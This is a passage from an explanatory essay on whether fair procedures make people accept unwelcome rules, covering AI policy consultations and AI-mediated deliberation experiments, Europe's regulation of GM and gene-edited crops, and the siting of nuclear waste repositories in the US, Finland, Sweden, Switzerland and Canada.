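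Australia fits that verdict less well, because its government did more than politely acknowledge submissions. Its response named some of them, including those of the software company Salesforce, the Insurance Council of Australia and an anonymous individual. After submissions had called for specialist oversight, the government also set up a temporary expert group to design safeguards, which worked until the end of September 2024. This was a modest change, and the government may have already planned it.

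An outsider also can't tell whether officials ignored a comment or considered it and rejected it for good reasons. The government can show this by publishing its reasons, as Australia partly did. Whether this would make people more accepting is uncertain. In the Swedish experiment on immigration policy, politicians who listened and explained themselves did no better than politicians who only listened.

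Nobody measured whether Australians thought their consultation was fairer than Colombians thought theirs was, so the comparison shows that the procedures differed but not that the public noticed. Expectations of consultations are low in any case. Aaronson and Moreno cite an OECD finding that on average only 32 per cent of people in its member countries, which are mostly rich democracies, think their government would be likely to adopt opinions expressed in a public consultation.

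### Experiments that change the process

The surveys and conjoint experiments on AI measure which institutions and goals people prefer. Few studies vary how the rules were made, and none of those described so far followed people to see whether they later accepted an AI rule they had opposed. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes to AI. Nearly 60 per cent used surveys, and 12.4 per cent used survey experiments. Only 17 dealt with AI ethics and governance, and some of these were purely theoretical.

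A useful experiment would apply the Swedish design to a proposed AI rule and randomly vary whether the agency had consulted the public, only companies, or neither. Nobody seems to have done this yet.

Two recent experiments address the question more directly than the polls do, because both changed the process itself. *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) focused on people on the losing side of a decision. Its experiment involved 181 online workers and covered raising the minimum wage, considering race and gender in hiring, and favouring domestic over foreign workers. None of these is a rule about AI, which was used only as a tool for running the process.

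In one part of the process, an AI interviewer talked to participants for about 45 minutes about their lives and opinions. In the other, participants explored a chart that placed people according to how likely they were to support a policy. Clicking on a person brought up a short biography and recordings of that person describing relevant experiences. Participants were randomly assigned to do one part, both or neither. The final decision always went against the participant's stated preference.

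People who had used the chart considered the decisions more legitimate, trusted the process more and understood other people's views better. They did not consistently become more curious about people who disagreed with them or more willing to talk to them. The result suggests that hearing why others want a rule can make losing easier to accept, but most consultations on AI don't give people a chance to hear those reasons. However, the study had only 181 people, about 45 in each of four groups, and all of them answered straight after a process that researchers had designed to be considerate.

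The other experiment was about AI policy. Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, asked 746 people to help divide an AI safety budget among four priorities. For the topic of privacy, the priorities included limits on government surveillance and consent for the use of personal data. Most of the researchers work at Google DeepMind, an AI developer, which has an interest in how such rules are made. Every participant tried three processes:

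- in direct discussion, they debated the budget themselves with four AI agents, each playing a different person;
- with a "pluralistic agent", an AI system interviewed them and then represented them in a discussion among agents;
- with a single AI, one model interviewed them and wrote the budget by itself.

Most participants preferred to take part directly, and they preferred having an agent to the single AI. On a scale where the single AI scores 0 and direct discussion scores 100, having an agent scored 82 for fairness and 68 for satisfaction. These scores don't show how large the gap between the single AI and direct discussion was. People who try three processes in a row may also notice differences they would miss if they tried only one.

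The higher rating for direct discussion fits the theory of voice, but unlike in a public hearing, the other participants were all machines. The Swedish researchers varied the decision separately from the procedure, whereas here the procedure produced the budget. If direct discussion moved the budget closer to what a participant wanted, some of its advantage in fairness may be due to outcome favourability.

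A separate experiment by Anthis and colleagues raises a question about relying on such ratings. They ran 5,947 discussions in which AI agents represented simulated people, and measured each person's influence by how close the final budget came to the one that person wanted. For example, if someone wants to divide the money 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent and the group settles on 25 per cent each, the differences are 15, 5, 5 and 15, which add up to 40. Half of that is 20, so the similarity between the two budgets is 100 − 20, or 80.

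Agents gained influence when their instructions told them to write longer messages, be less cooperative or ask for specific numbers. They also had more influence when they spoke later in the discussion, or when they ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 rather than one of four other models. The agents in the human experiment had stricter instructions, including to be honest and write less, so participants may not have faced the same inequalities. In a real consultation, though, a company could write better instructions for its agent than a private citizen could, and pay for a stronger model. The citizen might well still call the process fair, because the interview would be polite and the budget would look reasonable.

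## Genetically modified crops in Europe

Europe's dispute over genetically modified (GM) crops has lasted thirty years, long enough to show what became of the rules and far longer than researchers followed participants in any of the experiments. GM crops are plants whose genes scientists have altered in a laboratory. Most of the crops that started the dispute carried genes that let them survive a weedkiller or kill the insects that ate them.

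### How the approval system stalled

The European Community, later the EU, passed its first GM laws in 1990. Companies had to get authorisation before they tested a GM plant in a field or put it on the market. *Public Perceptions of Agricultural Biotechnologies in Europe* (Marris, Wynne and colleagues, 2001) explains that many people in the industry and the European Commission hoped these cautious rules would prevent public opposition. For some years they seemed to, and British shops sold a GM tomato paste in the mid-1990s without much controversy. But in 1996 the first cargoes of GM soya and maize arrived from the United States. The soya was mixed with ordinary soya, so shoppers could not tell which they were eating.

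The EU authorised no new GM products after April 1998. In June 1999 five governments, including those of France and Italy, declared that they would block new authorisations until the EU had rules for labelling and tracing GM ingredients. This became known as a de facto moratorium because the approval law was still in force. Large supermarket chains had meanwhile promised to keep GM ingredients out of at least their own-brand products, and food manufacturers were changing their recipes.

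The EU then tried to repair the system. Its 2001 directive on releasing GM organisms replaced the earlier law, limited each consent to ten years, and required companies to monitor their crops after sale. Member states still decided together on each crop, as the British environment secretary Margaret Beckett told parliament (Hansard, 2004). From April 2004 shops also had to label food made from GM crops, even if no altered DNA remained in it. The only exception was for accidental traces of up to 0.9 per cent.

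Approvals resumed in May 2004, when the Commission authorised imports of a GM sweetcorn after national governments had failed to agree. In later cases, governments repeatedly split, neither side had enough votes to win, and the decision passed to the Commission. This was lawful, but it was unlikely to reassure people who already doubted that anyone accountable to them was in charge.

The system hardly worked for cultivation. An insect-resistant maize that the EU approved in 1998 is still the only GM crop its farmers grow commercially, mostly in Spain. Several governments banned it, claiming new evidence of risk that the EU's food safety authority did not accept. In 2015 a directive let governments refuse GM crops without claiming that they were dangerous, on grounds such as land use, farm policy or the effect on other farmers. Within months 17 of the 28 member states had excluded their whole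 territory, as had Scotland, Wales, Northern Ireland and the Belgian region of Wallonia.

The restrictions on GM crops have lasted very well. The 2001 directive is still in force, and the duties on labelling and risk assessment remain. But the regime failed almost completely to get safe crops into European fields, so whether it counts as durable depends on what it was for. The opt-out probably helped the restrictions last, because a government that disliked GM crops no longer had to fight the whole approval system to keep them out.

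### What people objected to

Marris and colleagues ran the PABE study, which the Commission funded. Between September 1998 and October 1999 they held 55 focus-group sessions with ordinary citizens in France, Germany, Italy, Spain and the United Kingdom. They also interviewed officials, companies and campaigners about what they thought the public believed. They list twelve key questions that participants raised, grouped here by subject.

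| Subject | What participants asked |
|---|---|
| Need and benefit | Why do we need GM crops? Who will gain from them? |
| Decision and choice | Who decided to develop them, and how? Why did nobody tell us before they reached the shops? Why can't we choose whether to buy them? |
| Strength of the regulators | Can regulators stand up to large companies? Will the controls work in practice? |
| Risk | Has anyone seriously assessed the risks, and who? What about long-term effects? How did the decision allow for what nobody can know? |
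| Things going wrong | Is there a plan for unexpected harm? Who will answer for it? |

Only three of the twelve questions are directly about assessing risk, and one of those is about who did the assessing. Participants assumed that science could not predict every effect of a new technology, and they did not demand zero risk. They distrusted official denials of this uncertainty. Most knew little about genetics, but they based their arguments on what they knew of how institutions had behaved in the past. They wanted labels partly to avoid possible health risks and partly to boycott the products and send the manufacturers a message.

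Focus groups show which arguments people use, but not how many people hold each view or which arguments would change their minds. Surveys help a little. *Biotechnology and the European public* analyses the November 1999 Eurobarometer, the EU's regular opinion survey, and finds growing opposition to GM food alongside continued support for medical and environmental uses of biotechnology. People were unwilling to accept the risks where they saw no real benefit or saw a moral problem.

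Ipsos' *GM Food* summarises a 2003 British survey of 1,363 people in which 85 per cent thought we don't know enough about the long-term effects on health, and 79 per cent agreed that organisations separate from government were needed to regulate GM food. Majorities this large mean that most people who worried about health also wanted independent regulators, so the survey can't show which concern mattered more. People who don't trust whoever calls a food safe have more reason to worry about eating it, and the focus groups suggest that people found the two concerns hard to separate.

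Perceived unfairness can't by itself explain why the rules broke down when they did, because distrust hardly varied. Marris and colleagues heard much the same arguments in all five countries, although the public controversy was much fiercer in some than in others. The arguments also stayed the same from 1998 to 1999, while the dispute in Britain and France grew sharply. For the rules to break down, campaigners, retailers or ministers had to act on the distrust.

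### GM Nation?

Britain made the most ambitious attempt to answer these objections with a better procedure. In 2001 an official advisory body, the Agriculture and Environment Biotechnology Commission, called for an open public debate before any decision to grow GM crops commercially. The government agreed and, according to Horlick-Jones, Walls and colleagues, pledged to take the public's views into account along with those of its experts. An independent board ran the debate, called GM Nation?, from 3 June to 18 July 2003.

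Rowe, Horlick-Jones and colleagues (2005) describe the debate's parts in *Difficulties in evaluating public engagement initiatives*. They were the debate's official evaluators and worked unpaid because the board could not afford an evaluation.

| Part | Open to | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Workshops in November 2002, to find out how people saw the issue | Invited participants, mostly not involved in GM issues | 9 workshops of 16 to 20 people |
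| National meetings | Anyone | 6 meetings, about 1,000 people |
| Regional meetings | Anyone | About 40 meetings |
| Local meetings | Anyone | More than 600 meetings |
| Website | Anyone | Over 24,000 visitors |
| Questionnaires, on paper and online | Anyone | 36,553 returned |
| Closed discussion groups, each meeting twice | People recruited to reflect the population | 10 groups, 77 people |

About 20,000 people attended the open meetings. For comparison, the American consultation on open AI models in 2024 drew 326 written responses.

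The British government first set aside £250,000 for a public debate on GM crops. Hagan's *Public debate or PR stunt?* reported that eleven of the government's own advisers called this sum "derisory". They warned that the debate might look like a public relations exercise. The Open University's *Achieving public dialogue* put the eventual budget at £500,000, less than a penny for each person in the country. Michael Meacher, environment minister until 2003, told the Open University that the government had not really wanted many people to take part. Meacher was a critic of GM crops who had just lost his job, so his account of ministers' motives needs some caution, but the advisers made a similar complaint before the debate began.

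In the official report, published that September, the board concluded that people were generally uneasy about GM and saw little reason to grow the crops soon. Just over half of the questionnaire respondents wanted no GM crops grown in Britain under any circumstances. *Most Britons 'oppose GM crops'* (2003), a BBC story that the campaign group GMWatch reposted, said that only 2 per cent would be happy to eat GM food. FoodNavigator's *GM Nation?* (2003) reported that participants also suspected the government had already decided, and that the board quoted the view that the debate was "only a camouflage".

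However, the respondents were self-selected. In the evaluators' survey of 1,363 people, 36 per cent opposed GM food (FoodNavigator, *British opposition to GM over-estimated, claims report*, 2004). The two figures come from different questions, so the gap between them is only a rough measure of how far the debate exaggerated hostility, but the evaluators did find participants more negative about GM food than the public as a whole.

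The 77 people in the closed groups were meant to be a check on this. Most had no fixed position at first, and they wanted to delay GM crops rather than abandon them. Over two weeks of reading and talking, they became more convinced of the medical benefits but also more worried about the risks, especially to health, which suggests that a debate may not calm people down. However, 77 people can't represent a country, as the researchers Scott Campbell and Ellen Townsend pointed out in *Nature*.

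Rowe and colleagues judged the debate against criteria from earlier research, including whether participants were representative, whether the organisers were independent and whether the results influenced policy. People at the national meetings enjoyed them and generally thought the organisers had run them fairly and competently. But the debate had too little time, its participants were unrepresentative, and it had only a minor influence on policy. The evaluators also criticised the board for being slow to decide what the debate was for. A committee of MPs reached a similar verdict, calling the debate "an opportunity missed" and criticising its funding and deadline, according to a news report that GMWatch reposted.

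So participants could think a meeting was fair and still believe it made no difference. In Thibaut and Walker's terms, they had some control over the process but none over the decision, and a fair meeting does not seem to have persuaded them that the decision was fair.

### What the government did next

Beckett announced the decision on 9 March 2004. According to European Sources Online's *GMOs* (2004), she acknowledged general unease about GM and little support for growing the crops soon. The government would oppose EU approval of the GM beet and oilseed rape it had tested on farms, and accept the GM maize only with limits on the weedkillers used with it.

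That split closely matches the results of the farm trials, which were published in October 2003, after the debate had closed. In the trials, fields of GM beet and rape had fewer weeds and insects than conventional fields, but fields of GM maize did not. The debate's questionnaires had given the government no reason to treat maize differently. This supports the evaluators' conclusion that the debate had no clear input into policy.

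Three weeks later the German company Bayer dropped its GM maize, the only one it could have grown in Britain. Times Higher Education's *Bayer decides against GM crop cultivation in the UK* (2004) reported that the company blamed government constraints for making the crop "economically non viable". Opponents of GM crops therefore got what they wanted, though hardly because anyone had listened to them. The evaluators had surveyed participants and the public before the decision, so their data can't show whether people who distrusted the debate came to accept what followed. A later survey could have separated the effect of a poor procedure from that of a welcome result.

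### Benefits, BSE, supermarkets and farmers

Other explanations for Europe's rejection of GM crops may work as well as fairness, or better.

The first GM crops offered shoppers no visible benefit. A farmer might spend less on spraying, and the seed company sold the seed, but the bread tasted the same. The Eurobarometer result and the support for GM medicines both fit this explanation. Marris and colleagues accept that participants preferred medical uses, but found that personal benefit was not the main reason. People also thought that medicines were tested more strictly and came with better information. The British tomato paste supports both the benefit and choice explanations, because it was cheaper than ordinary paste and clearly labelled. Neither its price nor its label stopped retailers from withdrawing it once the wider controversy had begun.

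BSE, or "mad cow disease", is another possible explanation. British ministers had assured the public for years that beef was safe, and in 1996 they admitted that the disease had probably infected people. GM soya arrived a few months later. Many officials and companies told the PABE researchers that BSE had destroyed public trust, but the focus groups disagreed. Participants saw BSE as one typical example among many of how such institutions behave. Even if they were right, BSE may have made that behaviour more vivid. BSE is also hard to separate from fairness as an explanation, because people complained partly that officials had hidden what they did not know. It does show that people judged the GM rules mainly by how other regulators had behaved in other fields, a record that no consultation on GM crops could have changed. Marris and colleagues therefore recommend that institutions behave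 consistently over many years and admit past errors, rather than improve their public relations.

Supermarkets probably did most to keep GM food off the shelves. Once large chains refused GM ingredients, farmers had few buyers for GM crops, whatever the law allowed. Labelling was meant to give shoppers a choice, but it strengthened this effect because manufacturers mostly avoided ingredients that would need a label. Europe still imports millions of tonnes of GM soya for livestock, and the resulting meat, milk and eggs need no GM label. This trade has lasted with far less protest, although people who object to how the rules were made should object to it too. This suggests that the visibility of GM ingredients matters at least as much as principle. However, the retailers presumably acted because they expected to lose customers, so distrust may still lie behind their decision.

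Protectionism may have made some ministers more willing to block approvals, but it doesn't explain the questions that people asked in the focus groups. The argument that the moratorium was meant to protect European farmers is based on who gained from it. The moratorium held up American crops, and the United States, Canada and Argentina challenged it at the World Trade Organization, where a panel ruled in 2006 that the EU had caused undue delays. Those delays don't prove a protectionist motive. European seed companies also lost sales, and the EU kept importing the GM soya that its livestock farmers needed.

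### The law on gene-edited plants

Gene editing changes a plant's DNA at a chosen point, often without adding a gene from another species. In 2018 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the GM rules covered gene-edited plants. Plant breeders and many scientists complained, and in 2023 the Commission proposed a separate law. Parliament and the member states' governments reached a provisional deal in December 2025 and adopted the law on 17 June 2026. According to the European Commission, it entered into force on 16 July 2026 but will apply only from 17 July 2028, so gene-edited plants remain under the old rules until then.

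The law creates two categories, which the European Parliament's *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their food and feed* (2026) sets out.

| | Category 1 | Category 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Which plants | Few changes, of a kind that conventional breeding could have produced | More extensive or complex changes |
| Before sale | A check that the plant qualifies | Risk assessment and authorisation |
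| Labels | On seed bags, but not on food | Full labelling and tracing |
| National ban on growing | Not allowed | Allowed |
| Use in organic farming | Banned | Banned |

Parliament insisted that category 1, the easier route, exclude plants engineered to tolerate weedkillers or produce insecticides. Most early GM crops had these traits. Applicants must declare their patents, and the Commission must study how patents affect breeders and farmers. These provisions respond to the old question of who gains, but they do not ban the patents.

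A coalition of 30 farming and food organisations welcomed the law, according to ISAAA's crop biotechnology newsletter (*Agri-Food Coalition in the EU Welcomes Approval of NGT Regulation*, 2026). Some supporters think it should have gone further. In *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU*, Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti (2026) say its remaining limitations include the excluded traits, the ban in organic farming and the lack of any route for gene-edited animals.

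Opponents have challenged the law in court. HNonline.sk's *Takáč pripúšťa žalobu na EÚ pre nové geneticky modifikované plodiny* (2026) reported that in July more than 300 Slovak organisations, experts and public figures asked their government to sue, objecting that products could reach the market without labels or risk assessment. Slovakia sued in September. GMWatch's *Slovakia and German plant breeders sue the EU over new GMO rules* describes a second case, brought by a German association of organic plant breeders and others. The German foundation Aurelia Stiftung filed a separate complaint with the United Nations committee that oversees the Aarhus Convention, a treaty on public participation in environmental decisions, demanding risk assessment, transparency and public participation.

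Organised groups have therefore raised the old objections again, including the one about procedure. Some of these groups have a commercial stake, since organic breeders will have to keep gene-edited plants out of their seed. The lawsuits and the list of 300 signatories do not show what most Europeans think.

A court ruled in 2026 that ministers had made England's regulations on gene-edited plants unlawfully. According to GMWatch's *Court papers reveal Defra’s secret bid*, the government decided only weeks later to keep its policy of not requiring labels. Clarke (2026), in *High Court ruling on gene editing puts SPS deal at risk*, reported that the ruling could weaken Britain's position in talks with the EU, where it wants an exemption for gene-edited crops. A flaw in how a government makes a rule can evidently put the rule at risk in court, whether or not the public has noticed the flaw.

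No judgment had come in the EU cases by December 2026. The lack of reaction from shoppers means little so far, because the 1990 laws also went largely unnoticed until GM food arrived six years later. The first category 1 foods will test the rival explanations for opposition to GM food better than the soya did. Some of the plants in development, such as low-gluten wheat, offer shoppers an obvious benefit, but the food will carry no label. If people objected to GM food because it didn't benefit them, they should accept the wheat. If they mainly resented having no choice, they may object once they learn they have been eating it.

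## Choosing sites for nuclear waste

People at the GM Nation? meetings could state their views but had no power over the decision. Some governments have given the public more power when choosing where to bury nuclear waste. Spent reactor fuel stays dangerous for many thousands of years, and most countries that have it plan to seal it in a repository, a network of tunnels hundreds of metres underground. A repository benefits the whole country, but one community has to live beside it. The United States Congress chose the site itself, while Finland and Sweden let candidate municipalities refuse.

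### Yucca Mountain

Congress began with a procedure that looked fair. The Nuclear Waste Policy Act of 1982 told the Department of Energy to compare several sites and then look for a second repository elsewhere, so that no region would take all the waste. The chosen state could object, but a majority in both houses of Congress could override the objection. In May 1986 President Reagan approved three sites for detailed study: Deaf Smith County in Texas, Hanford in Washington state, and Yucca Mountain in Nevada. The department suspended its search for a second site in the eastern states, where most of the reactors stood.

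In December 1987 Congress dropped the comparison and, in a budget bill, directed the department to study only Yucca Mountain. The Speaker of the House came from Texas and the majority leader from Washington state, while Nevada had four members in Congress. Nevadans called it the "Screw Nevada bill". The bill also offered the state $10 million a year, rising to $20 million once waste arrived, if it gave up its right to object, but Nevada turned the money down.

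The formal decision came 15 years later, in 2002:

- on 15 February President George W. Bush recommended the site to Congress;
- on 8 April Nevada's governor, Kenny Guinn, used the state's right to object;
- on 8 May the House of Representatives overrode the objection by 306 votes to 117;
- on 9 July the Senate did the same, after a deciding vote of 60 to 39.

The department applied for a licence in 2008, although the law had required it to start taking waste by early 1998, according to the Washington Examiner's *Why Trump is now looking beyond Yucca Mountain for storing nuclear waste*. The Obama administration suspended the project, and the first Trump administration asked for money to revive it in three successive budgets, but Congress refused each time, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026).

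Nevadans disliked the plan from the start. Surveys in the late 1980s found that about 70 per cent would vote against it, and the Nevada Agency for Nuclear Projects, which fights the repository, reports 40 years of opposition from leaders of both parties. Nevadans objected both to the waste and to the way Congress had sent it to them, so the survey answers mix the two complaints. Opposition may be softening. In *Why a Nevada congressional candidate is pro-Yucca Mountain*, Racker, Mueller and colleagues (2026) ask whether the subject is still untouchable in state politics, though one candidate is weak evidence of a change in public opinion.

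In late 2026, Yucca Mountain was still the only site the law allowed, but it held no high-level waste. Patteson (2026) reports in *Five states selected as candidates for nuclear waste storage* that more than 95,000 tonnes have piled up around the country. The 1987 choice has remained law through seven changes of president but has never been put into practice. In January 2026 the Department of Energy invited states to volunteer for "campuses" that could include waste disposal. Three Mile Island Alert's *bill for hubs takes Yucca off the table* names the five finalists from July as Idaho, Louisiana, Oklahoma, Tennessee and Utah, and describes a draft request to Congress to end Yucca Mountain's special status. Nevada's two senators, both Democrats, have a bill to do the same, and the Office of Senator Catherine Cortez Masto (2026) quotes her colleague Jacky Rosen's demand that any repository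 have the consent of the community around it. Congress had not changed the law by October, when Nevada Democrats were again trying to repeal it, according to Boger (2026) in *Dems look to repeal Yucca Mountain as Trump admin shifts nuclear hopes*.

### Finland and Sweden

Finland's government set a timetable in 1983 that called for a site to be ready for approval by 2000. The Nuclear Energy Act of 1987 set the order of decisions. A company applies for a "decision in principle", the safety regulator gives a preliminary opinion, and the council of the proposed municipality votes. The council can veto the application, and neither the government nor parliament can overrule it. If the council agrees, the government decides whether the project is good for society as a whole, and parliament votes on that decision.

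The power companies studied five areas from 1987 and later narrowed the list. Posiva, the waste company they set up, applied in 1999 to build a repository on Olkiluoto, an island in the municipality of Eurajoki that already had two reactors. Eurajoki's council had opposed a repository until 1994, but in January 2000 it voted 20 to 7 in favour. The government approved the project that December, and parliament confirmed it in May 2001 by 159 to 3.

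The safety review took far longer than the politics. Posiva applied for an operating licence in December 2021. The ministry first asked the regulator for its opinion by the end of 2023, then extended the deadline in stages to June 2026. The regulator found no obstacle in August, and on 22 October 2026 the government granted the licence, the first anywhere for a spent fuel repository. World Nuclear News' *Posiva given go-ahead to operate Finnish used fuel repository* (2026) reports that Posiva can't bury anything until the regulator has made a final inspection, and that the company has given no start date. Xinhua's *Finnish regulator backs operating license for world's 1st spent nuclear fuel repository* (2026) mentions that Finland also bans imports of nuclear waste, so people in Eurajoki know that they won't receive waste from other countries.

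Sweden found a site after a bad start. In the 1970s and 1980s, the industry's waste company, SKB, and its predecessors searched for suitable rock without asking the people who lived there, and drilling teams met angry protests. SKB staff told visitors from a British advisory committee that they had since learned "you can't just turn up with a digger" (nuclear-news, *UK's Committee on Radioactive Waste Management (CoRWM) visit to Sweden's radioactive waste facilities*, 2026). In 1992 SKB invited every local authority in the country to take part.

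Two small northern municipalities, Storuman and Malå, let SKB carry out desk studies and then held referendums. In 1995, 71 per cent of voters in Storuman voted against going further, and in 1997, 54 per cent did in Malå. SKB left both and turned mainly to places with or near nuclear plants. Nyköping withdrew and Tierp's council narrowly refused, while Oskarshamn and Östhammar agreed to test drilling. In 2009 SKB chose Forsmark, in Östhammar, because the rock there was drier.

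Approval then took more than a decade. Nuclear Engineering International's *Construction of Sweden's used fuel repository begins* lists SKB's application in 2011, a court hearing in 2017 and the court's opinion to the government in 2018. Östhammar's council approved the repository by 38 votes to 11 in October 2020, and the government approved it in January 2022. Construction began in 2025, and SKB expects to open the site in the mid-2030s, but the regulator must approve a safety report before SKB can start tunnelling.

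SKB's regular polls have found roughly three-quarters or more of Östhammar's residents in favour of the repository. The company had an interest in the result, but the council vote was almost as one-sided. The polls show that SKB ended up in a place that wanted the repository. The contrast with Storuman doesn't show a change of mind, because these are different towns.

### An offer of money in Switzerland

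*The Cost of Price Incentives* (1997), by the University of Zurich economists Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee, tested whether compensation can make an unwelcome decision fair. In 1993 interviewers asked 305 residents of Wolfenschiessen, a village in central Switzerland, whether they would accept a repository for less radioactive waste that the authorities were considering putting there, and 50.8 per cent said they would.

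The interviewers then repeated the question, adding that parliament had decided to compensate every resident. The offer was about $2,200, $4,400 or $6,500 per person each year, depending on the interview. Support fell to 24.6 per cent and was no higher for the larger sums than for the smallest. When the interviewers offered more to the people who had refused, only one changed their mind.

Frey and Oberholzer-Gee argue that payment crowds out public spirit. When no money is offered, people consider whether their village should do its share for the country, and about half think it should. Offering money makes the request seem like a sale, which many people refuse. A large payment might also make people suspect a large danger, but only about 6 per cent of respondents agreed that it did. Some may have been holding out for more money, though higher offers also failed.

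These checks don't remove one weakness in the design. Everyone heard the question first without the offer of money and then with it, and no comparison group heard it twice without the offer. Being asked again may have made some people doubt their first answer. This is very unlikely to have halved support by itself, but it could account for part of the fall.

Wolfenschiessen also voted for the real project in 1994, when it came with large annual payments to the community. So payment doesn't always destroy support, and the way it is offered probably matters. In the survey, parliament had fixed the sum and the villagers could only accept or reject it, whereas in the actual negotiations the community knew what it was agreeing to and could bargain.

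The other countries paid their hosts too. Eurajoki got property tax and help with a new home for its elderly residents. In Sweden the industry agreed in 2009 to fund local development in both finalist municipalities and to give about three-quarters of the money to the one that lost. Because Oskarshamn got more for losing, it was hard to argue that Östhammar had sold its consent. The offer to Nevada, by contrast, made payment conditional on giving up the right to object, which was what made the procedure tolerable.

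### Reactors, trust, rock and a senator

Nevada and Eurajoki differ in many ways besides the right to refuse, and some of those differences could explain the results on their own.

Living with reactors is the most serious of them. Eurajoki and Östhammar both had nuclear plants, as did the two runners-up, Loviisa in Finland and Oskarshamn in Sweden. In 1999 surveys, around 60 per cent of people in Eurajoki and Loviisa said they would accept a repository, but most people in the two Finnish candidates without reactors opposed one. In a reactor town, the waste is already there, in pools beside the plant, and burying it may look like an improvement. Nevada has no nuclear power plant, so all the waste would have come from elsewhere. The outcome was better for Eurajoki than for Nevada, and a government could have sent the waste to reactor towns without giving them a veto.

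Still, a nuclear past doesn't guarantee consent. Nyköping has a nuclear research site, but it withdrew. The government tested nuclear weapons next to Yucca Mountain for four decades, which left many Nevadans with a lasting distrust of official assurances about radiation. Carlsbad, New Mexico, had no reactor, yet its leaders lobbied for a deep repository for military waste, which has operated since 1999.

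Trust in national government is also higher in Finland and Sweden than in the United States. High trust could make people believe the safety regulator and the promise of a veto. But it doesn't explain why the Swedish industry met protests in the early 1980s and willing councils twenty years later, since Swedes' trust in their politicians fell over most of that period. In that time the industry changed how it approached towns and what kind of town it approached.

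The geological argument is weaker. SKB had established by the late 1980s that Sweden had suitable rock almost everywhere, so geology can't have determined the region, though it did decide between two municipalities that had already agreed. At Yucca Mountain, staff at the US nuclear regulator concluded by 2015 that the design could meet the safety standards, although the department still lacked some of the land and water rights it needed. Nevada disputes the science and has never been able to argue its case at a full licensing hearing. Because Congress stopped the comparison in 1987, nobody knows whether Texas or Washington had a better site, so it is hard to answer Nevada's suspicion that the choice was political.

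Many Americans would simply point to Harry Reid. The Nevada senator led the Senate's Democratic majority from 2007 to 2015 and made stopping the project a priority. Barack Obama, campaigning in Nevada, a swing state, had also promised to stop it. This explains very well why the money stopped when it did. A less powerful senator might have lost, as Nevada did in 2002.

Even after Reid retired in January 2017, Congress refused the Trump administration's requests for funds. In 2018 the House voted 340 to 72 to revive the project, but the Senate never took up the bill. Nevada had a vulnerable Republican senator that year, so the state still had more influence than its size would suggest. Political power therefore explains both the choice of Nevada and the project's failure, since Texas and Washington used it to escape selection in 1987 and Nevada later used it to block the site. Perceived unfairness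 helps explain why Nevada's politicians of both parties kept opposing the site for decades when they might have taken the money and the jobs. We can't separate its effect from plain dislike of nuclear waste, but Nevada would have had a weaker grievance to campaign on if it had lost a proper comparison of three sites.

### Canada's willing hosts

Canada is a useful check, because its site is hundreds of kilometres from the nearest power reactor. After a three-year national dialogue, the government decided in 2007 to bury the country's spent fuel at a place with "willing and informed" hosts, in the words of the Government of Canada's *Deep Geological Repository*. The Nuclear Waste Management Organization (NWMO), funded by the waste's owners, began looking for hosts in 2010. More than twenty communities volunteered, and by 2020 two areas in Ontario remained. In each, the NWMO promised to ask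 both the municipality and the local First Nation whether they were willing to host the site.

Both municipalities agreed to host the repository, but support was much stronger in Ignace than in South Bruce. South Bruce, close to one of the world's largest nuclear plants, held a referendum in October 2024 and voted in favour by 1,604 to 1,526, on a turnout of 69 per cent, according to the American Nuclear Society's *South Bruce votes yes on hosting Canadian repository* (2024). Its mayor hadn't expected such a close result and spoke of healing divisions in the community, Global News reported in *Mayor didn't expect tight result in Ontario community vote*. In Ignace, a remote former mining town in the northwest, 77 per cent voted in favour in a community poll, and the council then agreed unanimously in July 2024. Wabigoon Lake Ojibway Nation, the First Nation nearby, also voted to go ahead,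 and on 28 November the NWMO chose the site between Ignace and the First Nation.

The town with reactors nearby was evenly split, while Ignace, which has none nearby, was keen. That weakens the idea that only reactor towns say yes. But Ignace had its own reasons to agree. It is small and has lost much of its industry, and in May 2026 it announced that it had received C$10 million under its hosting agreement, more than C$8,000 for each of its roughly 1,200 residents. People in Wabigoon Lake have also received payments. Critics can reasonably ask how free a choice is when a community has few other prospects, but overruling Ignace for its own good would not be obviously fairer.

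NWMO's *Regulatory process* estimates that the project will have public hearings in 2029, a decision in 2030 and construction from 2033. Wabigoon Lake is running its own approval process alongside the federal one. An opinion article in Policy Options (2025) by two critics of the site points out that the nation had described its vote as agreement to begin the process, not as final approval.

### Who gets to refuse

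Eagle Lake First Nation, about 80 kilometres downstream of Canada's chosen site, argues that the site lies in its traditional territory and that the nation should have had the same right to consent as Wabigoon Lake. The NWMO refused to recognise it as a host, and the nation went to court on 20 December 2024. Canadian Lawyer's *Eagle Lake First Nation v. The Attorney General of Canada et al* lists the case as ongoing. The Assembly of First Nations, the national body for First Nations, wants the NWMO to seek consent from every affected nation, including those along the transport routes.

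Dryden, a larger city that provides services to the region, has a milder complaint. It expects heavy demands on its housing and services but has no hosting agreement. One resident of the area asked in the Impact Assessment Agency of Canada's *Deep Geological Repository (DGR) for Canada's Used Nuclear Fuel Project* consultation why Ignace had a vote and Dryden did not. This is a complaint about procedure, although the resident also strongly opposed the outcome.

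Most of these disputes involve the same disagreement. People living next to the site often want it because they get the jobs and the money, while the wider region gets the lorry traffic and the bad reputation but few benefits. In England, two borough councils in Cumbria voted in January 2013 to continue looking for a site, but the county council ended the search on the same day.

| Site | Closest community | Wider region | Who could refuse | Result by late 2026 |
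|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yucca Mountain, US | Nye County's commissioners backed finishing the licence review | Nevada opposed | The state, until Congress overrode it | Stalled since 2010 |
| Wolfenschiessen, Switzerland | Village voted in favour, 1994 | Canton voted against, 1995 and 2002 | The canton | Abandoned |
| Cumbria, England | Two borough councils in favour, 2013 | County council against | The county, in practice | Abandoned |
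| Olkiluoto, Finland | Council in favour, 20–7 | No vote | The municipality | Licensed to operate |
| Forsmark, Sweden | Council in favour, 38–11 | No vote | The municipality, except in special cases | Under construction |
| Revell Lake, Canada | Ignace and Wabigoon Lake in favour | Eagle Lake opposed, Dryden critical | The two hosts, by NWMO policy | Under assessment |

The sites that went ahead are the ones where only the closest community could refuse. Under Finnish rules, Nye County might well have accepted the waste, and Nevada would have had no say. Finland and Sweden gave the decision to the level of government most likely to agree, rather than finding a way to satisfy everybody. Their wider regions, unlike Nevada or Dryden, put up little opposition.

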